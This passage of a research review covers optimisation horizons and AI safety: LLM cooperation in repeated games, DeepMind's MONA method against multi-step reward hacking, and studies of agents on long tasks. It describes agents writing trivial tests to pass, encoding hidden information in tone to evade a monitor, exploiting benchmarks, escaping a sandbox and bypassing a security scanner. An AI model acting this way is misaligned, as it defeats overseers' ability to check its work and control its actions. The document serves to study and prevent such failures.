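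Payne and Alloui-Cros found that Google's models adapted to the conditions, exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models remained highly cooperative, which was catastrophic for them in hostile populations. In one tournament, Gemini displaced all but one of its rivals, including the OpenAI model. But each tournament ran only once, and its population changed from phase to phase, so models in tournaments with different ending probabilities also faced different opponents. Differences in cooperation between tournaments may partly be a response to those opponents.

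The models often mentioned the ending probability in their explanations, but they didn't always use it correctly. In one game with a 25% chance of ending after each round, Gemini wrote that it should favour short-term points because of that chance, and defected. Its opponent was a forgiving version of tit-for-tat that answers a defection with cooperation 10% of the time. Cooperating would have given up 1 or 2 points in that round and raised the chance that the opponent cooperated in the next from 10% to 100%. If Gemini kept cooperating, that increase would be worth an average of 2.7 points, or just over 2 after allowing for the chance that the game ends first. Gemini didn't know which strategy it faced, but a 25% chance of ending was not by itself a good reason to defect.

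The next table compares the horizons that the four studies stated with the level that sustained mutual cooperation requires in each game.

| Study | Stated γ or δ | Lowest value that can sustain cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 0.1, 0.5, 0.99 | 0.2 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 0, 0.5, 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | 0.25, 0.75, 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Tewolde and colleagues, same partner | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.5 |

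Only Tewolde and colleagues' values all lie on the same side of the threshold. This explains much of the apparent disagreement, but not why some models cooperate on both sides of a threshold or change their behaviour when the incentives haven't changed.

### Memorised games

Language models' training data includes a great deal about the Prisoner's Dilemma, so they may recognise the game and repeat what the literature recommends. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memorised moves would help little in their tournaments, because the ending was uncertain and some opponents were other language models. But the literature also contains the general lesson that players cooperate more when they expect a longer game, and a model could apply that lesson without calculating anything.

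Tewolde and colleagues made the game harder to recognize by leaving out its name and calling the moves A0 and A1. Even without the familiar labels, most of their models defected in single games and cooperated in repeated ones. The models could still have recognized the game from its payoffs. Of the four dilemmas in the study, they performed best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect this is because it is simple or especially common in training data.

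All four studies kept each game's payoffs fixed. A stronger test would change the payoffs along with the horizon. In the donation game, cutting the recipient's gain from 5 points to 1.5 would raise the threshold from 0.2 to 0.67. At γ = 0.5, a model that calculates should then switch from donating to defecting, while one that has only learned that patient players cooperate would probably keep donating.

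### Trained-in niceness

Developers train chat models to be helpful, and some of that training may carry over into games. GPT-4o mini fits this explanation best. It donated at every discount factor in Zhu and colleagues' experiment and kept donating when it knew the number of rounds. But without gossip, it donated only 36% of the time in a game of indefinite length, so its donations depended on gossip but hardly at all on the horizon.

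Differences in how models cooperate seem to depend more on the particular model than on the company that makes it. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe cooperativeness as a characteristic of OpenAI's models, and GPT-4o mini was also the stronger of the two OpenAI models in their tournaments. But the cooperation rate of OpenAI's o4-mini in the donation game rose from 1% to 97% when γ rose from 0.1 to 0.5. Google's models also differed from each other. Gemini 2.5 Flash adapted in the tournaments, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite barely responded to γ in the donation game.

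Niceness explains less of the newer models' behavior. In Tewolde and colleagues' one-shot games, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the dilemmas, while the five models from 2025 almost always defected.

### Reasoning effort

DeepSeek-V3.1 offers the cleanest comparison because Zhu and colleagues tested it both with and without thinking. Thinking lowered its donation rate from 27% to 0% at γ = 0.1 and raised it from 94% to 100% at γ = 0.99, so the model followed the incentives more closely in both cases. At γ = 0.5, however, it donated less often with thinking (80%) than without (90%), although donating was the better choice.

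A model can defect in a single game without explicit reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash defected in Tewolde and colleagues' single games even when they turned off its reasoning and told it to answer without explanation. To explain this, they speculate that developers now train both reasoning and non-reasoning models on text that earlier models produced while reasoning.

Reasoning also doesn't guarantee that a model understands its opponent, which it must do to judge whether cooperation will benefit it later. Zheng and colleagues had people and models play rock-paper-scissors against a program with a fixed rule. After a loss, the program repeated its move, and after a win, it switched to the move that its last one would have beaten. On average, people won 6.4 more rounds than the program, while the models won 6.4 fewer. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did worst, winning about 20 fewer rounds than the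 program.

### Prompt wording

Changing the prompt without changing the horizon can have as large an effect as changing γ. Zhu and colleagues' standard prompts asked agents to reflect before acting. When the researchers removed this step at γ = 0.99, Kimi K2 fell from 73% to 0% and Qwen3-235B from 69% to 0%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rose from 60% to 98%.

The standard prompts also explained how to find an equilibrium and advised using backward induction in games of known length. Without this advice, DeepSeek-V3.1 in thinking mode and o4-mini still donated every time at γ = 0.99. But Zhu and colleagues report this check only for games of indefinite length at that discount factor, where donating is worthwhile, so the advice may have contributed to the defection at γ = 0.1 and in games with a known last round.

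In another version, recipients could send only a 0 or a 1 instead of a written message. With the same stated horizon (γ = 0.99), o4-mini donated 20% of the time when the prompt didn't explain the digits, and 99% of the time when it said that 1 was a positive signal and 0 a warning. Without the explanation, o4-mini wrote that uninterpreted signals gave it no credible future benefit from donating.

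The newest models in the four studies date from late 2025, and developers have released far more capable ones since. If later models follow the stated incentives more closely, as the reasoning models did in these studies, their cooperation will depend more on the prompt's description of the game's length and of how others will respond.

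## Whether short optimisation horizons prevent reward hacking, and what they cost

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind shortened the optimisation horizon in training, rather than describing a horizon in a prompt. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), targets multi-step reward hacks, such as blocking the camera and then scoring twice. Developers usually patch reward hacks after noticing them, by changing the reward so that the bad behaviour no longer increases it. Patching fails if nobody notices the hack, and MONA is meant to prevent hacks that nobody would detect.

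### Ordinary training and MONA side by side

Myopic training gives an agent no incentive to learn strategies, good or bad, whose rewards come later, whereas ordinary training does. MONA restores some foresight without lengthening the optimisation horizon. An overseer estimates how useful each action will be for the rest of the task, and the agent receives that estimate as an immediate reward, called approval.

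| Training method | What the agent maximises when it chooses action i |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + … to the end of the episode |
| Myopic optimisation | rᵢ |
| MONA | rᵢ + Aᵢ |

Here r is the reward from the environment and A is the overseer's approval. The overseer can be a person, a hand-written formula or another model, but it must predict the action's consequences without observing them.

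For example, suppose the agent in the camera grid world can push one box into the hole in 4 steps, or take 15 steps to block the camera and push in both boxes (these distances are made up). Each box earns 1 point, each step loses 0.01, and there is no discounting. The overseer's approval of a move is the reward it expects if the agent then delivers one box as intended. Delivering the box would take 3 more steps and earn 0.97 after a first move towards the hole, but would take 5 more steps and earn 0.95 after a first move towards the camera.

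| First move | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the hole | 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 | −0.01 + 0.97 = 0.96 |
| Towards the camera | 2 − 0.15 = 1.85 | −0.01 + 0.95 = 0.94 |

The ordinary agent heads for the camera because its first move gets credit for the second box. The MONA agent heads for the hole as long as the overseer sees no point in moving towards the camera, even if the overseer doesn't know that the camera can be blocked.

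Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this, using a definition from Tom Everitt and coauthors. An agent has an incentive to control something if its action can affect that thing and, through it, a reward used to evaluate the action. Under ordinary training, an action affects the next state and, through it, every later state and reward in the episode, so the agent has an incentive to control all of them. MONA evaluates an action only by the immediate reward and the approval, which both depend on the state that the action directly affects. The agent therefore has an incentive to control that state, the reward and the approval, but nothing later.

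This leaves the agent with a reason to influence the approval, for example by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. The theorem also describes only what training rewards, so an agent trained myopically may still plan ahead for other reasons.

### An agent that writes its own tests

The first experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024. The model read a programming problem, wrote ten tests, and then wrote a solution. Another copy of the model graded the tests from 0 to 1 on whether they were valid and correct. The solution's score was the share of those tests it passed, minus a small penalty for long code. Neither score measured whether the tests covered the whole problem, so the model could score higher by writing tests that were correct but far too easy.

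The test grade counted only a tenth as much as the solution's score. An agent trained on their sum could therefore give up the entire test grade and still earn more reward, if this raised the share of tests it passed by more than 10 percentage points.

Farquhar and colleagues trained the model ten times with each method on 649 problems and kept another 500 for evaluation. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in that ordinary training credited the tests with the solution's later score, while MONA did not. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing trivial tests and solutions that passed them without solving the problem. It earned more of the measured reward than the MONA agent but did worse on high-quality tests that neither agent had seen. The MONA agent's solutions kept improving.

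Both agents tried the hack during training, so MONA's success cannot be explained by its agent failing to find it. But the set-up was somewhat artificial. The model could already solve such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They believe this instruction affected how it explored and learned.

### An agent that hides its reasons

In the second experiment, the same model assessed invented loan applications. It first summarised each application, then accepted or rejected it based on the summary alone. The model was supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the summary.

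The data made nationality very useful. The correct decision matched the applicant's nationality every time, but matched whether their income exceeded their expenses only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best average score without using nationality was

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4,

while an agent that used nationality could score 1.

In five training runs with each method, the MONA agent scored roughly 0.4 and the ordinary agent scored higher, though the monitor found almost nothing to penalise in either. To find out why, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary agent's score dropped sharply, but the MONA agent's did not. The ordinary agent had learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant belonged to the nationality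 that the data always rejected.

In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The agent still didn't mention it and still signalled it through tone, which suggests that the monitor hadn't taught it to hide what it was doing. The researchers think the model already tended to leave nationality out before training, and that this shaped what it learned. The experiment is therefore good evidence that rewarding an outcome can teach a model to encode information covertly, but weaker evidence that penalties from a monitor cause the concealment.

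The researchers also checked whether the hack took two steps. They gave the agent's summaries to an untrained copy of the model and compared its decisions with the agent's. Early in ordinary training, the summaries' tone misled the copy almost as much as it misled the agent, so the agent didn't yet need to coordinate its two steps. Later, the agent became better than the copy at reading its own signals.

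Both language-model experiments had episodes of only two steps, so they compared optimisation horizons of one and two steps. The researchers studied longer horizons in the camera grid world.

### Changing the horizon one step at a time

The board was four squares by four, and episodes lasted at most 50 steps. Farquhar and colleagues computed the agent's policy by value iteration, a method that works backwards from later rewards to earlier actions. Each repetition extends the optimisation horizon by one step, so they could test every horizon from 1 to 50. For the approval, they calculated the reward an agent behaving as intended would expect from each state, then added random noise to imitate an overseer with imperfect foresight.

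When approval was accurate, an agent with a one-step horizon delivered one box as intended. As the horizon grew, the agent became more likely to block the camera and deliver both boxes. When approval was noisier, a one-step horizon was often too short for the agent to complete the task. Even with a lot of noise, the agent performed well without hacking over a middle range of horizons.

The made-up distances from the earlier example show why such a range can exist even with no approval. Suppose an agent that blocks the camera first delivers one box on step 10 and the other on step 15. The table gives the reward each plan earns within the horizon.

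| Optimisation horizon | Deliver one box directly | Block the camera first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | −0.03 | −0.03 | No reason to do either |
| 4 steps | 0.96 | −0.04 | Intended behaviour |
| 10 steps | 0.96 | 0.90 | Intended behaviour |
| 14 steps | 0.96 | 0.86 | Intended behaviour |
| 15 steps | 0.96 | 1.85 | Hack |

The safe range runs from 4 to 14 steps because the intended task takes less time than the hack. In the actual experiment, the agent started from random positions, so the number of steps each plan took varied. The share of hacking therefore rose gradually with the horizon instead of jumping from none to all.

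Further tests fit this explanation. Without the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task. On a larger board, both the task and the hack required longer horizons. Another version had four partly see-through boxes, and the agent had to place one, two or three of them in front of the camera to block it. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before it hacked.

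An agent with no approval was better at avoiding the hack than one with very noisy approval, so bad forecasts can be worse for safety than none. However, an agent without forecasts is less capable at short horizons.

Setting the horizon just below the time a hack takes could block it, but a designer who knew that time could probably penalise the hack directly. If the hack is unknown, so is the range of safe horizons, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that designers would have to make a conservative guess.

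Because practical systems don't use value iteration, the researchers also trained a neural network on the grid world. It learned the intended behaviour with MONA and the hack with ordinary training. In a harder test, they started with a network that always hacked. MONA training replaced the hack with the intended behaviour in about as many steps as learning that behaviour from scratch. MONA therefore removes the benefit of hacking, as the theory predicts, and doesn't merely steer the agent away from discovering the hack.

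### When approval comes from outcomes

Researchers distinguish outcome rewards, which grade the final result, from process rewards, which grade each step. Process rewards require the agent to do well at every step, but they did not stop the ordinary agents in the coding and loan experiments from learning multi-step hacks. Training also credited earlier steps with later rewards, so the agents learned steps that looked acceptable to the grader and set up a higher score later.

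Shortening the horizon isn't enough either if the grade for each step depends on what happens afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in another version of the loan experiment. The agent still had a one-step horizon, but each summary's grade was the score that an untrained copy of the model earned by using the summary to make a decision. The agent again learned to signal nationality through tone, because the copy responded to the tone and its score counted as the agent's immediate reward. The one-step horizon removed the agent's incentive to coordinate with its own later step, but the agent still had an incentive to influence the copy.

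The overseer therefore has to base approval on whether an action seems sensible in advance. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct this approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer judges an action | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help the overseer finish the task itself | The agent is limited to plans the overseer could carry out |
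| Predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on | The agent can still mislead the overseer about a single action |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task itself and observes the reward | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator earns approval |
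| Has the agent finish the real task | This is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning |

The main experiments used the second kind. Moving down the table lets the agent learn strategies the overseer would not have thought of, which can include dangerous reward hacks as well as useful strategies. The researchers tested only a few points on this range and left the rest to others.

Heath (2026), an independent researcher, took up that question in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. He first checked the original comparison in the data Farquhar and colleagues had released from the neural-network version of the grid world. He then replaced the exact approval with approval learned from examples. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely an action was to lead to intended behaviour and to hacking, respectively, and the agent's reward was the difference between their estimates.

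| Training | Hacked | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original data | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval, original data | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, Heath's best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The agent neither completed the task nor hacked in about 88% of cases, and as Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. His best run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. With more training, the agent might have learned the task, the hack or both. Most of his results also come from single runs, and the first two rows confirm the published data without repeating the training that produced it.

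### Hacks and strategies that MONA leaves out

MONA does nothing to prevent single-step hacks. In the coding experiment, an agent could still use a single step to write a solution that passes the listed tests without solving the problem. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people can detect single-step hacks more easily than multi-step ones, but this depends on how much an agent does in one step. If a step is a whole report or a large program, it may contain a scheme that a reviewer would miss. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, which could be quite small for a very capable agent.

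MONA also doesn't guarantee that an agent won't carry out a multi-step hack. The first step of a hack might earn high immediate reward, and the agent would then take it without aiming at the later steps. The researchers consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for hacks, because long hacks that look good are hard to find by chance.

Incentives are also harder to analyse when the horizon is longer than one step but shorter than the full episode. An agent with a three-step horizon takes into account its next action, which will depend on rewards one step further ahead. Rewards beyond its current horizon can therefore affect its current choice indirectly. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be more benign than optimising directly for the whole episode, but they have no proof.

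One experiment, which the researchers left out of their main results, was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each was guaranteed to value the item more in half of them. The researchers expected ordinarily trained agents to learn to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA agents, trained on one auction at a time, to keep competing. The ordinary agents tried various ways of coordinating, some of them covert, and earned more when they did. But they always went back to bidding up to their limits, as the MONA agents did. The researchers suspect a problem with the learning set-up. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a short horizon would prevent the kind of collusion that Calvano and colleagues' pricing algorithms learned.

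MONA prevents some good strategies. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. An overseer who forecast the value of each move would have rated it poorly, so a MONA agent would probably never have learned it. For Go, this would be a pure loss, because the designers want the agent to win and the reward measures winning perfectly. MONA is more attractive when the reward is unreliable, because a strategy that nobody understands may then be either brilliant or a hack.

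Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of MONA's designers, whether MONA could produce smarter-than-human AI. Two theorems by Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the answer depends on the overseer. If the overseer's approval of an action equals the reward that a perfect agent would go on to earn after it, MONA produces a perfect agent, despite its one-step horizon. If the approval equals the reward that a human expert would go on to earn, MONA produces an agent at least as good as the expert. At each step, the agent picks the action that leaves the expert in the best position to continue, which may be better than the action the expert would have picked.

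For instance, suppose an expert chooses an action that they expect to earn them 10 points, but another action would earn them 12. An agent that imitates the expert gets 10, and a MONA agent gets at least 12. But if a third action earns 20 only with a follow-up the expert would never find, and 5 otherwise, the MONA agent rejects it. Both theorems assume accurate forecasts and perfect optimisation.

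Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still detect and patch reward hacking before it did serious harm, and should improve monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and the developer doesn't trust the monitor to find them all. They also advised against using a monitor's score as a reward in full-horizon training unless the developer can tolerate encoded reasoning.

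This makes it hard to decide whether to adopt MONA. A developer who can see a hack can usually patch it more easily. One who can't see any hacks observes only that MONA lowers the measured score, and would have to accept that loss to avoid a harm that may not exist. An independent measure of quality, like the unseen tests in the coding experiment, would help, but MONA is most valuable where no such measure is available.

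### When a shorter horizon earns more reward

So far, a short horizon has lowered the reward that training measures. It can also raise that reward, for reasons unrelated to hacking. An agent usually has to estimate the effects of its actions from limited experience, and a long horizon magnifies errors in those estimates.

Suppose an agent can take a safe 0.5 points now or try a gamble. With probability p, the gamble gives 1 point in every later step, and otherwise it gives nothing. The designer evaluates the agent with γ = 0.9, so a successful gamble is worth 0.9/(1−0.9) = 9 points. If p is 2%, the gamble is worth only 0.18 points and the agent should take the safe option. But the agent has to estimate p from five past attempts.

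There is a 10% chance that at least one of those attempts succeeded. In that case, the agent estimates p at 20% or more. If it plans with γ = 0.9, it values the gamble at 1.8 points or more and wrongly takes it. If it plans with γ = 0.5, it values a successful gamble at only 1 point, so it takes the gamble only if at least three of the five attempts succeeded, which almost never happens. The agent with the shorter horizon therefore makes the better choice more often, even though the designer judges both agents by the longer horizon.

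The shorter horizon can also do harm. If p is actually 20%, the gamble is worth 1.8 points and the agent should take it. With γ = 0.9 it does so 67% of the time, and with γ = 0.5 only 6%. After 1,000 attempts instead of five, an agent with γ = 0.9 would almost always choose correctly in both cases, so it would no longer have a reason to shorten its horizon.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, analyse this tradeoff in general. Their agent estimates how the environment works from n samples of each action in each state, then follows the policy that is best according to its estimates. It plans with a discount factor γ that may be lower than γₑ, the one the designer uses to evaluate it. They prove that with probability at least 1 − δ (here an allowed chance of error, not a continuation probability), the agent's loss compared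 with the best policy is at most

(γₑ − γ)Rₘₐₓ / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + (2Rₘₐₓ / (1 − γ)²) × √(ln(2SAΠ/δ) / 2n),

where Rₘₐₓ is the highest possible reward per step, S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and Π is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ. The first term is the loss from ignoring distant rewards, and it falls to zero as γ rises to γₑ. The second is the loss from inaccurate estimates. It rises with γ and falls as the agent gets more data.

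Π, the set of policies that could be optimal for some way the environment might work, grows with γ because an agent that gives future rewards more weight relies more on predictions that could be wrong. At γ = 0, if there are no ties, the only optimal policy is to take the highest immediate reward in every state. With 10 states and 2 actions, there are 1,024 possible policies, and as γ approaches 1, Π contains at least 256 of them. An agent that chooses among so many policies with little data can easily overfit by picking one that fits accidents in its data. A lower γ limits overfitting by making Π smaller.

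The next table shows the bound for 10 states, 2 actions, γₑ = 0.9, Rₘₐₓ = 1 and δ = 0.05. For simplicity, it uses Π = 1,024 throughout, which overstates the second term.

| Planning γ | Loss from ignoring distant rewards | Total bound, 1,000 samples | Total bound, 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 8.7 | 8.2 |
| 0.7 | 6.7 | 8.5 | 7.2 |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 9.1 | 6.3 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 16.5 | 5.2 |

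With 1,000 samples of each action in each state, the bound is lowest at about γ = 0.7. With 10,000 samples, it is lowest at γ = 0.9, so the agent should plan over the same horizon the designer uses to evaluate it. These upper limits are quite loose. No policy in this example can lose more than 10 points, so a bound of 16.5 is uninformative.

In practice, the effect appears with far less data. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems of this size, with γₑ = 0.99, and gave the agent between 5 and 50 short runs of experience. Its loss was often lowest at an intermediate γ, and the best γ tended to increase with the amount of data. *POMRL* (2022) finds that the best γ also increases when the agent starts with accurate prior knowledge of the environment, which has a similar effect to extra data.

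A similar limit applies to planning depth. *Certified World Models* (2026) tested agents that simulate the future with a learned model of Acrobot, a standard control task. The agents earned the most reward when they simulated 41 steps ahead with one version of the model and 78 with another. At 164 steps or more, they never succeeded, because the simulation's errors had grown too large.

### Agents that see only part of the situation

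The best horizon depends on more than the amount of data. Lefebvre and Durand (2025) argue in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* that a shorter horizon may be especially useful when an agent can't fully observe its environment, as is common outside simulations.

*On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari, 2016) examines what an agent with an accurate model loses by planning over a short horizon. The loss depends partly on how much the agent's actions affect later states. If they have no effect, the agent loses nothing by being myopic. A recommender whose suggestions don't change what users want later is an example, though Carroll and colleagues' work gives reason to doubt that real recommenders are like this.

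Lefebvre and Durand prove that partial observation can only reduce this measure of the agent's influence, as the agent perceives it. If several states look the same, the agent can't tell which one its action led to, so its actions appear to make less difference and it has less use for a long horizon.

To test this, they generated 10,000 random problems with 10 states each and varied how many states the agent could tell apart, from all 10 down to 8, 6, 4, 2 and 1. For each version, they found the discount factor above which the best policy stops changing. Planning further ahead than this gains nothing and makes the agent more vulnerable to errors in its estimates. The fewer states the agent could distinguish, the lower this threshold tended to be. When all states looked alike, a myopic agent did as well as any other.

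They also trained neural networks to balance a pole on a moving cart, using five discount factors from 0 to 0.98 and three levels of sensor noise. They trained 10 networks for each of the 15 combinations and tested each network 100 times. Without noise, a discount factor of 0.98 did best. With moderate noise, some lower discount factors could do better. With heavy noise, every network failed.

The evidence from the random problems is limited because the agents responded only to their latest observation. An agent that remembered earlier observations could often work out which state it was in, and would then benefit more from a long horizon. The theory also covers only problems with a finite number of states.

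### Why less overfitting is not the same as more safety

These results don't further support MONA, because they concern inaccurate predictions rather than a flawed reward. Farquhar and colleagues point out that an agent can hack its reward even if its predictions are perfect. In their grid world, value iteration used the exact rules of the environment, and the agent still hacked its reward at long horizons.

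| | Less overfitting | Less reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Problem that the short horizon reduces | Inaccurate estimates | A reward that differs from the designer's aim |
| Effect on the specified reward in the real environment | Higher | Lower |
| Effect on what the designer wants | Higher, if the reward matches it | Higher, if the agent can still do the task |
| Benefit with unlimited data | Disappears | Remains |

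As an agent gathers data, Jiang and colleagues' result favours lengthening its horizon, because a longer horizon lets it earn more of the specified reward. But in the camera grid world, the agent earns more of that reward by blocking the camera. An engineer who keeps raising γ for as long as the measured reward improves may therefore raise it past the safe range, because the measured reward also goes up when the hacking begins.

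## Whether longer tasks make current agents less safe

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA by varying the optimisation horizon while keeping the task the same. Most research on current coding and business agents instead gives them longer tasks, without controlling for how their training credited later rewards. In these studies, the horizon is the length of the task. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out in *The Horizon Gap* that task length is independent of how much text a model can read at once and of whether a system remembers earlier sessions.

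### Why length could matter by itself

Suppose an agent whose objective never changes takes an unauthorised action on one step in a thousand. If the steps are independent, it will take at least one such action in about 10% of 100-step runs and 63% of 1,000-step runs.

Longer tasks are also harder to check. A program with 5 features has 10 pairs of features that could interact badly, while one with 50 features has 1,225, so testing each feature separately misses more problems. Human reviewers also see a smaller share of the work. A reviewer with time to read 5,000 lines of code can read only a tenth of a 50,000-line program.

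All of this would apply even to an agent that optimises only one step ahead. A higher rate of bad outcomes on long tasks is therefore not evidence that the agent optimises for distant outcomes.

### How far tests overstate the quality of code

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, had coding agents write 30 programs from scratch. They measured length by the size of a reference program that passes every test, from about 1,500 lines for a parser to 110,000 for an operating-system kernel. The agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, most of which check one feature each. Hidden tests then check combinations of the same features. The reward-hacking gap is

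share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

For example, one database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. It could join tables or group rows, but failed when a query required both.

The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. But code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

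More capable models had smaller gaps because nearly all models passed nearly all the visible tests, and the stronger ones passed more of the hidden tests. But no model eliminated the gap. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, had average gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points under all three search procedures that Zhao and colleagues tried.

A gap doesn't show that an agent tried to cheat. When the researchers inspected the programs, they found few deliberate exploits. More often, the agent had built features that each worked alone but failed when combined. This can happen because a program is too hard for the model, which would also explain why stronger models did better.

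In one of the deliberate cases, a supposed C compiler passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure kept the version with the higher visible score. This selection happened after training, so the model's discount factor did not affect it.

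The visible tests also became sparser as programs grew. Tasks under 10,000 lines averaged 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines, or about ten per thousand lines, while tasks over 25,000 lines averaged 54 for 45,600 lines, or about one per thousand. Weaker checks may therefore explain part of the trend. But adding visible tests of combined features had mixed effects. It reduced the gap from 35 points to 9 for the SQL database, increased it by 25 points for the C compiler, and barely changed it for several other programs.

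Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a much longer program, a 186,000-line C compiler, under continuous human supervision and using a standard suite of more than 900 test programs. The compiler's gap on SpecBench was 14.5 points, compared with a median of 55 for autonomous agents on the same task. But 150 of SpecBench's 299 hidden compiler tests come from that standard suite, so they weren't new to this compiler. If it passed all 150, it passed about 66% of the rest, and its gap on those would be about 31 points. That is still below the median, but supervision and better tests could each explain the difference.

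An earlier study by the same group, included as an appendix, varied the length of the run while keeping the tasks the same. Agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors. They were scored on each program's speed in isolation, but the real aim was to train a whole model faster. The gap between success on the score and success on the real aim grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The extra steps were further attempts at the same small task, so the study is better evidence about repeatedly selecting for a flawed score than about longer tasks.

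### How often agents try to cheat on long tasks

In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked directly for agents' attempts to bypass the intended work. Their 20 tasks would take human experts an estimated 40 to 400 hours each. They tested 13 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that runs the model in a loop and gives it tools. Each combination attempted every task five times, for 1,300 runs in total, and none had a success rate above 30%. The researchers then audited the record of every run with the help of a language model.

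| Finding | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Agent attempted an exploit | 13.8% |
| Agent submitted work containing an exploit | 10.2% |
| Submitted exploit earned reward | 0% |

The first two figures are lower bounds, because the audit finds only exploits that leave a trace. The zero may also be too low, since an exploit that got past both the tests and the audit would count as an honest success. Still, the checks caught all 132 exploits that the audit identified. Before accepting a task, the designers had an adversarial agent try to cheat on it, and they fixed the weaknesses it found.

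GPT-5.5 submitted exploits in 26.0% of its runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22.0% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. All three attempted the same tasks, so task length can't explain the differences between them. The harness may matter too. In an analysis of failed runs on part of the benchmark, reward hacking accounted for 57% of GPT-5.5's failures in one harness and 24% in another.

These results show that agents attempt exploits on long tasks. Desai and colleagues can't determine whether agents do so more often than on short tasks, because their benchmark has no short tasks.

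### What failed inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) is a first-hand account of problems with a model trained to work autonomously for very long periods. OpenAI had given staff limited access to the model and was monitoring its use.

In one incident, the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions called for posting them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the restricted environment it ran in, and then posted its results publicly. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. In another incident, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, it found a way around the scanner and openly said it was doing so.

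OpenAI paused access and made four changes:

- It built new safety tests from the incidents.
- It trained the model to take fewer unauthorised actions and to remember its instructions better over long runs.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a run and can pause it.
- It gave users more ability to inspect and control what the model was doing.

The second change addresses forgetting, a problem that length itself can cause. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that a model trained to remember them stayed aligned for longer. An agent that forgets a restriction may break it without having acquired a new goal.

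A longer run also gives the monitor more evidence of misconduct. A hypothetical monitor with a 10% chance of noticing each suspicious step would notice at least one of 20 such steps 88% of the time, if the detections were independent. OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the misaligned actions. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks before it published the post.

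OpenAI's account can't show how the risk changes with the length of a run, because it gives no rates and the new model also differed from its predecessors in capability and training. The account is strongest as evidence that a persistent agent can fail in ways that evaluations of shorter runs miss.

### Losing the thread or pursuing the wrong goal

A rival explanation is that long runs go wrong mostly because agents become confused. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a daily fee of $2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final net worth of $2,218 over five runs, but it sold nothing in its worst run. Every model failed in some runs, usually after the agent wrongly assumed that a delivery had arrived. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and then tried to report the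 daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

Running out of memory doesn't seem to explain these breakdowns. Across models, the day sales stopped had a correlation of only 0.167 with the day the model's memory filled up.

Confusion was also more common than reward hacking in SWE-Marathon. In a sample of 526 failures attributable to the agent, 42% involved code that didn't work, 31% involved running out of time and 15% involved reward hacking. One agent made the same tool call 877 times in a row.

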